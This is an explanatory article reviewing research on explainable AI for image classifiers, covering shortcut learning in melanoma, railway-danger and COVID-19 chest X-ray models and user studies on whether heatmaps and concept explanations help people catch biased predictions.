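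Even a real divergence can be hard to judge, as it was with Sourget and colleagues' chest X-ray models, which detected fluid around the lungs in images that didn't show the lungs. The 2025 melanoma paper cites a similar case from Kimeswenger and colleagues, in which a network and pathologists relied on different parts of tissue images to recognise basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Comparing those regions can't show whether the network found subtle signs that the pathologists overlooked or used something irrelevant.

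Agreement on the region doesn't guarantee a sound model either. The pet classifiers in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* had maps concentrated on the animal, yet changing the background reversed most of their answers. Models can also focus on the right object and misidentify it, as Agarwal and colleagues' CLIP model did when it confused chimpanzees and siamangs.

In the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, Grad-CAM values were on average 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it for the classifier trained on dermatologists' annotations, but only 4.1 times as high for the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers conclude that the ordinary network learned false associations more often. Its balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 80% compared with 81% for the annotation-trained classifier. Similar accuracy doesn't rule out false associations, though, because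 the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

Images from a different clinic are more informative, and the 2025 study included some:

| Balanced accuracy | Same sources as the training images | Different clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on dermatologists' annotations | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 83.6% | 77.1% |

The ordinary network lost 6.5 points of accuracy at the new clinic, and the dermatologist-like classifier lost 9.6. If the ordinary network had relied more on shortcuts specific to the training images, it should have lost more than the other classifier. The confidence intervals at the new clinic are about ten points wide, so the annotations might still have given some protection that this test was too small to detect. Both classifiers might rely on a shortcut that also worked at the new clinic. A more direct test would be to add a ruler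 or a surgeon's ink mark beside harmless moles and measure Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score.

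## Railway danger: do people object when a model uses the background?

The dermatologists trusted the classifier slightly more when it named the criteria they had used themselves. To catch a shortcut, people also have to notice when a model uses something irrelevant and count this against it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people do this by asking 59 participants to rate a simulated model that classified photographs of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. Some explanations suggested that the model relied on the scenery behind the person. These explanations did not lower the ratings on average, and in some cases they seem to have raised them.

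### Explaining a decision with similar images

A concept-based explanation is meant to show what a model responds to, such as fur or a person close to the rails. With TCAV, the user has to think of the concept first. Other methods find concepts automatically and present each one as a set of images that produce similar activity inside the model.

*CRAFT*, which helped people predict the wolf and husky classifier, finds concepts by splitting a table of numbers into two smaller ones. The table *A* records the network's internal activity on many image fragments, with one row per fragment. The method looks for tables *U* and *W*, without negative numbers, that reproduce *A* as closely as possible:

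*A* ≈ *U* × *W*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is the activity pattern of one concept, and each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in one fragment. In an invented example with three internal units, "person near the rails" has the pattern (2, 1, 0) and "brick wall" has the pattern (0, 1, 3). A fragment with the activity (2, 2, 3) contains one portion of each concept, and one with (4, 2, 0) contains two portions of the first and none of the second. The software shows what a concept means by displaying the fragments that contain the most of it.

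The software then estimates each concept's importance by randomly reducing the concept amounts and measuring how much the model's output varies. If the score for "dangerous" is 3 × (near the rails) + 1 × (brick wall) and both amounts vary equally, "near the rails" accounts for 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90% of the variance.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) extend layer-wise relevance propagation to trace relevance through a single internal unit. They display the images in which that unit contributed most to the answer, rather than those in which it was most active. A unit can be very active without affecting the answer, so their images better show what the model uses.

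They applied this to an ImageNet network and found units that recognised safes partly by a watermark. The examples for one of these units also came from classes such as whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs had similar watermarks. But the same unit helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could have removed a core feature of those classes.

In the railway experiment, a background that recurs across the similar images suggests a shortcut. Suppose a model labels a person near the tracks, in front of a brick wall, as being in danger. If it used only the person's distance from the tracks, the similar images should show people near the tracks against varied backgrounds. If a quarter of the images in the dataset contain that wall, five images chosen without regard to it would all show it only 0.1% of the time.

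A repeated background is weaker evidence of a shortcut when the dataset itself links the wall to the danger. If 95% of the people near the tracks stand in front of the wall, there is still a 77% chance that all five examples from a model that uses only distance will show the wall. The repetition is therefore a reason to test the model on images where the wall and the distance conflict, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

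### The experiment

In each trial, participants saw a still photograph with the model's answer and said whether the answer was correct. They then saw five example images and rated how well the model had done its job, from 0 ("very poorly") to 100 ("very well").

Müller and Klausing varied four features of the examples: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced relative to the tracks, their action, and the background. The first three are core features. The background was irrelevant because all the photographs came from one railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially. Each feature matched the classified photograph either in all five examples ("same") or in only two or three ("varied"). The researchers spread the 16 resulting combinations over 128 trials.

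Before the experiment, participants watched a video about how such explanations work. In it, the researchers warned that examples can be too similar to the classified image, leaving it unclear whether the model will recognise other images. They illustrated this with a model that recognises dogs.

| Feature | Average rating, same | Average rating, varied | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 | < .001 |
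| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 | < .001 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 | < .001 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 | .100 |

Participants who applied the warning to the background should have given lower ratings when the background was always the same. Instead, the average rating was 1.4 points higher. The published *F* value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 3.1 points for this difference, so the experiment is fairly strong evidence against even a small average drop in ratings.

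An average near zero could also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. Müller and Klausing therefore counted the people whose average ratings for same and varied backgrounds differed by at least 5 points. Of the 59 people, 14 preferred the same background by at least that much, 5 preferred a varied one, and the other 40 had a smaller difference. If both preferences were equally common in general, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about 6% of the time.

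### When the distance was wrong

When the distance varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same (*p* = .010). The background had no effect when the distance was the same in all the examples (*p* = .899).

Examples with varied distances and a constant background suggest that the model ignores how close people are to the tracks and relies on the location instead. Such a model might label everyone at one level crossing as being in danger and miss a person lying on the rails somewhere else. Müller and Klausing conclude that participants "even encourage shortcut learning". They contrast this with overfitting, which they define as using irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones. Participants seemed indifferent to overfitting, since the background made no difference when all three core features matched (*p* = .696).

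"Encourage" is too strong, because participants still gave higher ratings when the distance matched. They only preferred a model that seemed to use the background to one that seemed to use neither the background nor the distance. That preference may be reasonable, since the first model could well be more accurate on pictures like the training pictures.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than for the core features. An analysis with five factors (the four features, plus whether the participant agreed with the model) tests 31 effects, and one or two would fall below *p* = .05 by chance. The three interactions involving the background have *p* values of .014, .039 and .046.

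Müller and Klausing suggest that participants wanted at least something to match. If so, the preference for the same background should have been clearest when all three core features varied, but it was not significant there. It appeared only when the distance varied and the action matched. They also suggest, though they call this highly speculative, that people expect model explanations to work like human ones, in which keeping irrelevant details constant makes the relevant difference easier to see.

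### Precise examples and general ones

An earlier experiment suggested that people like the examples to be as similar as possible. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to rate a similar simulated model in 60 trials. The table shows the five kinds of explanation for a photograph of a person walking on the tracks.

| Kind of explanation | What the five examples show | Average rating |
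|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking on, beside or away from the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, with no consistent action or relation to the tracks | 31.9 |

Participants rated the generalisations lower than the precise examples, and no better than examples that all showed the same wrong action (*p* > .9). Müller had expected the generalisations to do as well as the precise examples, because they suggest that the model recognises what makes the situation dangerous. In their written comments, participants often complained that examples were too imprecise, but never that they were too precise.

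Müller offers three explanations. Participants may not have noticed the actions, since only 39% of their descriptions of the examples mentioned them. They may have thought the model was supposed to find the most similar images possible. Or the precise examples may already have been general enough, because they showed different people in different places. It's also debatable whether a person's action is irrelevant to danger, which is why the later experiment included the background.

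The irrelevant examples come closest to a pure shortcut, because they share only a surface feature such as blue jeans. They received the lowest ratings, so people do object when an explanation contains nothing relevant. But participants mentioned a surface feature in only 42% of their descriptions of these examples. Many may have objected to the missing tracks without realising that the model seemed to rely on clothing.

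Participants' ratings also depended heavily on whether they agreed with the model's answer. When they agreed that a situation was dangerous, they gave the model an average of 44.3 even with irrelevant examples, the worst type of explanation. When they thought it had wrongly answered "dangerous", they gave it a similar score, 40.7, even with precise examples, the best type.

### Answering an easier question

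Müller and Klausing's main explanation for the indifference to the background is substitution, the tendency to replace a difficult question with an easier one. To judge the model, participants had to work out from the examples which features it used and then decide whether it should use them. The easier question is whether the examples correctly show the things that matter for danger. Because the background doesn't matter for danger, people who answer the easier question ignore it, while people who answer the harder one lower their rating of the model for using it.

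As support, they cite Müller's *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), in which 33 participants rated a simulated system that highlighted people in railway scenes. Müller told them that the system only had to detect people and could not judge risk. The participants still gave it 36.3 out of 100 when it missed a hard-to-see person less than 40 metres away in the train's path, compared with 68.6 when the person was equally close but outside the path.

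Danger influenced these ratings, although judging danger was not part of the system's task. It is still reasonable to treat a miss as worse when it could kill someone, particularly in a safety check. These participants may have understood the question and given more weight to the most serious errors.

Substitution also can't explain why the same background raised ratings when the distance varied, because a feature that people ignore should have no effect in any trial. Müller and Klausing did not ask participants which features they thought the model used. Some participants may have overlooked the repeated background, since the examples were small and all came from the same facility. Others may have noticed it and thought it was useful. Train drivers infer danger from the surroundings, so on a real railway the background is partly a core feature.

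### Ratings and direct questions

The researchers simulated both the model and its explanations, which let them control every feature but made the shortcut unusually easy to see. A real model might produce examples that were all taken in the countryside or in sunny weather, without repeating the same scene. Novices who don't object to an exact repetition would probably miss this subtler pattern too. Railway or machine-learning experts might be more critical, and moving images might change how people judge danger.

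The rating scale is a bigger problem. Participants rated the model's performance, so the experiment did not measure trust in its future performance or reliance on its advice. Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies also showed that a high rating doesn't mean that someone missed the shortcut.

People do better when researchers tell them what to look for and ask about it directly. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. They showed participants explanations for images with this border and asked whether it had affected the prediction. With concept-based explanations, participants recognised 89.1% of the cases in which it had and 72.6% of those in which it had not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With Integrated Gradients, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, which is close to guessing. Yet the participants who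 saw the Integrated Gradients maps were the most confident. This task was easier than the railway one because participants already knew about the border and didn't have to decide whether using it was a fault.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) also replaces the overall rating with a more specific task. The method works with models that first detect a set of concepts and then predict the label from them. An expert reviews the explanation of each concept and marks the ones to remove, such as the beach or the grass behind a bird. The software measures how strongly each marked concept appears in every training picture, then retrains the model with more weight on pictures that break the usual link between concept and label, such as a waterbird on grass. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model.

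## Chest X-rays: clinicians assisted by biased models

Clinicians know far more about the images they judge than the railway participants, who rated a simulated system. Some of the best-documented shortcuts also come from radiology. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians predictions from both ordinary and deliberately biased models. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance.

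### Shortcuts in X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. They had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took these from one collection and the X-rays of uninfected people from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the label in 5% of the training pictures, but X-ray datasets combined in this way had no such exceptions.

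DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt COVID-19 detectors to see what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. The second had 1,596 X-rays of infected patients and 96,270 others, all from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but their performance fell by half on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on held-out images from it and poorly on the first.

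The researchers measured performance by the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, so losing half probably means losing half the margin above guessing, a fall from nearly 1 to around 0.75. But the University of Washington's Allen School reported in a news item (2021) that accuracy fell by half, which would make a nearly perfect detector no better than guessing.

*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found the same problem in three published detectors. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on test images from COVIDx, the public collection used to develop them. Their performance dropped steeply on images from elsewhere, and they could not distinguish the diagnoses on images from a hospital trust in Leeds. Their heatmaps often marked bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in the lungs typical of COVID-19.

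A network can perform worse at a new hospital without using a shortcut, because real signs of disease can also look different on another machine. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Simpler networks lost as much performance, and the drop remained when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

They also edited the images. X-rays usually carry a small letter marking the left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. The researchers swapped these letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray. The swap multiplied the uninfected patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and divided the infected patient's by about 280 (a decrease of 5.63). When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the uninfected patient's odds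 by more, and none lowered the infected patient's odds by more. In another image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the infected patients' X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

These figures come from individual images, and they don't mean that the networks ignored the lungs, because a network can learn from both the lungs and the rest of the image. When the researchers trained an image generator to make uninfected patients' X-rays look infected, it made the lungs cloudier as well as changing the markers and image borders.

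A network may do well at a new hospital because a shortcut also works there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both the original and the new hospital, and either could be linked to the diagnosis at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained at the new hospital came from shortcuts.

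Better data collection can remove some of these links. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the faulty detectors was probably rare or nonexistent.

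Other shortcuts come from treatment. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists networks that recognise a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) by the chest drain used to treat it. These networks therefore work best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

Networks can even use X-rays to predict things that have nothing to do with medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which a network predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. It also produced saliency maps for these predictions. A knee doesn't show what someone eats, but an X-ray may contain clues to the hospital or the patient's background, which could be linked to diet. A radiologist who saw the map without knowing what the network was predicting might well find a medical reason for the marked region.

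### Nine patients with respiratory failure

Jabbour and colleagues ran their study as an online survey in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a median age of 34. Each was asked to read nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

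The clinicians first judged two vignettes without a model to set a baseline. They then judged six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. For these six, 231 clinicians were randomly assigned to see only the predictions and 226 to see heatmaps as well. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that one other vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

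The model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. In the biased vignettes, the model was biased on one of the three diagnoses, for example by a rule based on the patient's age. Such a bias can also arise by accident. Michigan Engineering explains that if the doctors who labelled the training data had often missed heart failure in women, a model could learn that being female means a lower risk.

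The table shows the results. The accuracies in the last four rows are the baseline plus or minus the published change.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
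| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

These accuracy figures average over all three diagnoses, so if the biased model's predictions misled clinicians about only one of them, their accuracy on that diagnosis fell by about 34 points.

The result for the heatmaps is less certain than the researchers' conclusion that the heatmaps "did not mitigate this harmful effect". The 95% interval for the 2.3-point recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have undone almost two thirds of the damage or made it slightly worse. The study does show that they fell well short of undoing all of it. With the standard model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with heatmaps than without, but the intervals for those two groups overlap widely.

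The registration also gives less assurance than usual that the researchers chose the main outcome in advance. Trials are normally registered before they start, but trials.co's copy of the registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* (2023), lists the date of first posting as 17 October 2023, more than eight months after the survey ended. The late date probably made little difference, because overall diagnostic accuracy is an obvious main outcome for this study.

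### What a heatmap can show about age

Michigan Engineering shows a heatmap from the standard model for a patient with pneumonia. It highlights the left lung, which is clinically relevant. A heatmap from a biased model would be most useful if it highlighted something plainly irrelevant, such as a hospital tag.

A rule based on age doesn't correspond to one obvious place on the X-ray, because age affects the bones, heart, large blood vessels and lungs. If the heatmap marks the ribs or spine, a clinician may wonder what they have to do with pneumonia. If it marks the heart or lungs, it looks like a heatmap from a good model. Either way, she can't tell from the heatmap that the model has estimated the patient's age. Sourget and colleagues' glaucoma models had the same problem, because they used the right part of the eye but responded to its size.

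Clinicians also have to know how to read the heatmap. The first author, Sarah Jabbour, says in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A clinician who thinks the coloured area marks the disease, rather than the part of the image that influenced the score, will not see marked ribs as a warning. Colin and colleagues trained their participants to use heatmaps, and the best ones then helped people predict the wolf and husky classifier's output.

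Training might help, but unfamiliarity is probably not the whole problem, because even explanations in dermatologists' own terms did not significantly improve accuracy in the first melanoma study.

 

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can mislead because it looks sensible. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The model suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and participants answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The researchers chose the images so that the suggestion was right on 70% of them. They told participants that each condition used a different model, although the same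 classifier made all the suggestions.

Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues then sorted the cases into four kinds:

| | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| More correct explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

A heatmap protects a clinician from a shortcut only in the "revealing" cases, where a poor explanation exposes a wrong suggested diagnosis. In the "misleading" cases, the explanation describes something that is in the image, but the suggested diagnosis is still wrong.

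To compare the conditions fairly, the researchers fitted a statistical model of this form, where *p* is the probability that a participant judges an image correctly:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = baseline + suggestion + explanation + interactions + participant + image

The participant and image terms account for differences in participants' skill and images' difficulty. The interaction terms let the effect of an explanation depend on its quality and on whether the suggestion is right. The table gives the main differences in predicted accuracy.

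| Cases | Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Text against heatmap | −6.2 |
| Wrong suggestion | Text against both | −7.3 |
| Right suggestion, less correct explanation | Text against heatmap | +6.6 |
| Right suggestion, less correct explanation | Text against both | +5.7 |
| Revealing and convincing | Both against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Confusing and misleading | Heatmap against no explanation | −4.9 |

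Over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Written explanations mainly made people agree with the model more often, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. Heatmaps helped or hurt depending on whether their quality matched that of the model's suggestion, which a clinician can't know in advance.

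The size of the benefit from combining text and heatmaps is also a little uncertain, since the paper gives the gain in the revealing and convincing cases as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another. More importantly, the radiologists rated whether an explanation was clinically correct, not whether it showed what the classifier had used. An explanation could describe the lungs correctly even if the classifier had relied on a hospital marker.

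Participants' preferences did not reliably show which explanations helped. They ranked the text-only model best, with an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, and the heatmap model worst, at 3.11. They also thought the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the text-only model, though the two were equally accurate.

Plausible heatmaps can sway specialists too. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists judging suspicious breast findings reported that they revised their first decision when a plausible heatmap came with a stated certainty of 70 to 80%. This is only four radiologists' account of their own decisions, not a measured effect.

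People may also miss bad explanations because they are short of time. Kayser and colleagues' participants averaged 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation and 39.6 seconds with a heatmap. They had a reason to be careful, because the best fifth earned double pay. Yet they took no longer over less correct explanations than over more correct ones, as they probably would have if they had noticed the errors and stopped to check them. More time might therefore help only if something prompts clinicians to use it.

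### The heatmap and the diagnosis

Clinicians may also give the prediction more weight than the explanation. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians without a model were wrong in 27% of their judgements. The standard model's predictions reduced this by 2.9 points, or about a tenth of the errors. The biased predictions lowered accuracy from 73% by 11.3 points, a loss of about 15% of the correct judgements. If only one of the three diagnoses was affected, the loss for that diagnosis was closer to 46%. These shares are only rough measures of how often clinicians followed advice, because the standard model also made mistakes, but they don't suggest that clinicians discounted the biased predictions.

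Showing the heatmap before the diagnosis makes it easier to separate their effects. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) did this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, using X-rays of arms and hands rather than chests. Each participant received three of 21 examinations and decided whether there was an abnormality, first unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally with the model's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations (57.1%).

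| Average accuracy | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Model wrong, students only | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Model wrong, qualified only | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the model was right, the heatmap made no difference to accuracy. All the improvement came from the diagnosis, and it was significant (*p* = .007). When the model was wrong, accuracy fell with the heatmap and again with the diagnosis, but not significantly. Rainey and colleagues write that the heatmap lowered accuracy on all occasions, but their figures show no drop when the model was right. The heatmap did lower accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality (*p* = .015), and the diagnosis then raised it again.

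Participants saw a heatmap after each image but saw the diagnosis only after all the images in an examination, when they had more information. This order may make the diagnosis look somewhat more useful than it is.

Students reported more often than qualified radiographers that the model had changed their minds, both after seeing the heatmap (23.5% against 14.3%) and after seeing the diagnosis (32.7% against 19.3%). These figures are self-reported and include changes on examinations where the person and the model had agreed, so they are not comparable with the switching rate defined earlier. But students also lost more accuracy when the model was wrong, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

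Both groups became more accurate overall, but their trust fell. On a scale from 0 to 5, it dropped from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Lower trust was reasonable, since the model was right only 57.1% of the time. Some of the change could come from people dropping out, since 94 gave a rating at the start and 78 at the end. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether they contributed to the fall. By contrast, the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* covers seven studies of medical imaging, and explanations went with higher trust in four of them.

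The final accuracy of 60.6% is higher than that of either the participants or the model alone, so it technically meets the standard for complementarity. But the evidence is weak, because all three accuracies are close to the 50% that guessing would give, the averages varied widely between examinations, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones.

### From vignettes to hospital wards

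Jabbour and colleagues write that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI" (quoted in Physician's Weekly, 2023). Their study supports this for a first judgement from a written case. On a ward, clinicians can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a radiologist, or see that a treatment isn't working. They may also have less time and more interruptions. A vignette study can't show which of these differences matters more, or whether a wrong first diagnosis would have harmed a patient.

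Each clinician also saw only six predictions, too few to learn when a model fails. A clinician who used the same model for months might notice that it kept predicting pneumonia for older patients, or might just as easily get used to accepting its predictions.

The effect on diagnoses also depends on how many of the model's predictions are biased. In the survey, half were, but a model with a shortcut goes wrong mainly on patients for whom the accidental link it learned doesn't hold. If the published changes in accuracy applied on a ward, the model's advice without heatmaps would do more harm than good once more than about one prediction in five was biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)). With heatmaps, the threshold would be about one in three (4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1)). A model could therefore improve average accuracy while making diagnoses worse for a particular group, such as older patients or women.

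Hospitals could also divide the work between models and clinicians instead of asking clinicians to check every prediction. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a model read chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, and passed the ones it was uncertain about to physicians. This approach was more accurate than either the physicians or the model alone. It works only if the model is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, and a shortcut can make a network very confident in a wrong answer. DeGrave and colleagues' networks became far more certain of COVID-19 when an uninfected patient's X-ray carried the wrong marker, so such a system would not have passed that X-ray to a physician.

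## Objects, dog breeds and mushrooms: joint accuracy with heatmaps

In the chest X-ray survey, heatmaps helped clinicians recover little of the accuracy they lost to biased predictions. Other researchers have tested heatmaps with photographs of everyday objects, dogs, mushrooms and moles, and most found little or no gain in the joint performance of person and model. How much a heatmap could add depends partly on how often the model's shortcut fails.

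### How the mix of images changes the result

A hypothetical classifier relies on the background. It is right on 95% of ordinary images and 40% of images where the background conflicts with the object. A person who ignores the background is right on 85% of both kinds.

| Accuracy | 10% conflicting images | 50% conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 85% |
| Model alone | 89.5% | 67.5% |
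| Ideal switching | 94% | 90% |

The model's score in the first column is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5. "Ideal switching" means the person follows the model on every ordinary image and her own judgement on every conflicting one.

A person who always follows the model is 4.5 points more accurate than she would be alone when 10% of the images are conflicting, but 17.5 points less accurate when 50% are. The model and the person working alone are equally accurate when about 18% of the images are conflicting.

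To switch, she needs some sign that an image is conflicting, and a heatmap that marks the background could provide one. Suppose heatmaps lead her to overrule the model on a share *h* of the conflicting images and a share *f* of the ordinary ones. Overruling it gains 45 points on conflicting images (85 − 40) and loses 10 on ordinary ones (95 − 85). If *q* is the share of conflicting images, her accuracy differs from the model's by

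45 × *q* × *h* − 10 × (1 − *q*) × *f*

Suppose a person overrules the model on a fraction *h* of conflicting images and a fraction *f* of ordinary ones. If 10% of the images are conflicting, joint accuracy differs from the model's own accuracy of 89.5% by 4.5*h* − 9*f* percentage points. The heatmaps then help only if they lead her to overrule the model more than twice as often on conflicting images as on ordinary ones. If she overrules it on 60% of conflicting images and 10% of ordinary ones, joint accuracy rises to 91.3%, but if she overrules it on 60% and 40%, it falls to 88.6%. With 50% conflicting images, the difference is 22.5*h* − 5*f*, and even overruling the model at random improves accuracy. The same heatmaps could therefore look harmful in one experiment and helpful in another because the share of conflicting images differs.

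### Questions about the model and questions about the image

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Forty-seven of them compared the maps with no explanation. Of these, 55.3% found that the maps helped, 29.8% found that they hurt, and 70.2% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions.

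Müller found a clearer pattern when she separated the studies by task. In some, participants answered questions about the model, such as what it would output or whether it relied on an irrelevant feature. In others, they classified the image with the model's help, and only this task measures joint performance.

| Usual effect of saliency maps | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the model | No help, sometimes harm | Often helpful |
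| Question about the image | Sometimes helpful | No help, sometimes harm |

Someone who has to notice a shortcut while making a diagnosis is in the bottom right cell. The heatmap may show evidence of the shortcut, but she is looking for signs of disease, and a marked region can seem to confirm the model's answer.

Every cell has exceptions, and only 52.9% of the studies reported a statistical analysis. The difference between the two kinds of task is also slight. Müller points out that she counted matching a word to part of an image as a question about the image, but accepting or rejecting a model's label as a question about the model, although participants do much the same thing in both.

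### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special expertise to accept or reject labels from a ResNet-34 model trained on ImageNet. About half judged photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

All participants saw the photograph, the model's label and its confidence. They also saw a short definition of the label and three sample photographs. One group saw nothing more, and the others also saw one of these:

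- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- an Extremal Perturbation heatmap, which marks a small set of pixels chosen to keep the model's confidence as high as possible;
- a salient-object map, which marks the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier;
- the three training photographs with the same label that the network represented most similarly.

For comparison, the researchers also tested the model alone, accepting its label whenever its confidence was at least 55% for ImageNet or 50% for the dogs.

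On natural ImageNet photographs, with results weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur, the model alone made the right decision 80.79% of the time. People who saw only its label and confidence reached 84.79%, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.77%. Involving a person helped about as much as adding the best heatmap. People who saw the salient-object maps also scored well above the model, although these maps contain no information about what the classifier used. The gain from a heatmap may therefore come from drawing people's attention to the object.

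On dogs, the model alone scored 81.14%, and Nguyen and colleagues report 76.45% for people. In their abstract, they attribute this loss to the heatmaps. The groups with a heatmap did score below the model, but so did the group with only the confidence score. The loss came mainly from participants overruling the model when most of them couldn't tell similar breeds apart.

Results from a mixed set of images give better evidence that heatmaps can do harm. The set also included adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny pixel changes that make a model fail. The table shows the average accuracy per person on this set.

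| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On the dog images, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score (*p* < 0.024). The small drop with Grad-CAM was not significant. But the model was wrong on two thirds of the images the researchers had selected, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dogs. Most of the explanations made people more likely to agree with the model, which lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong.

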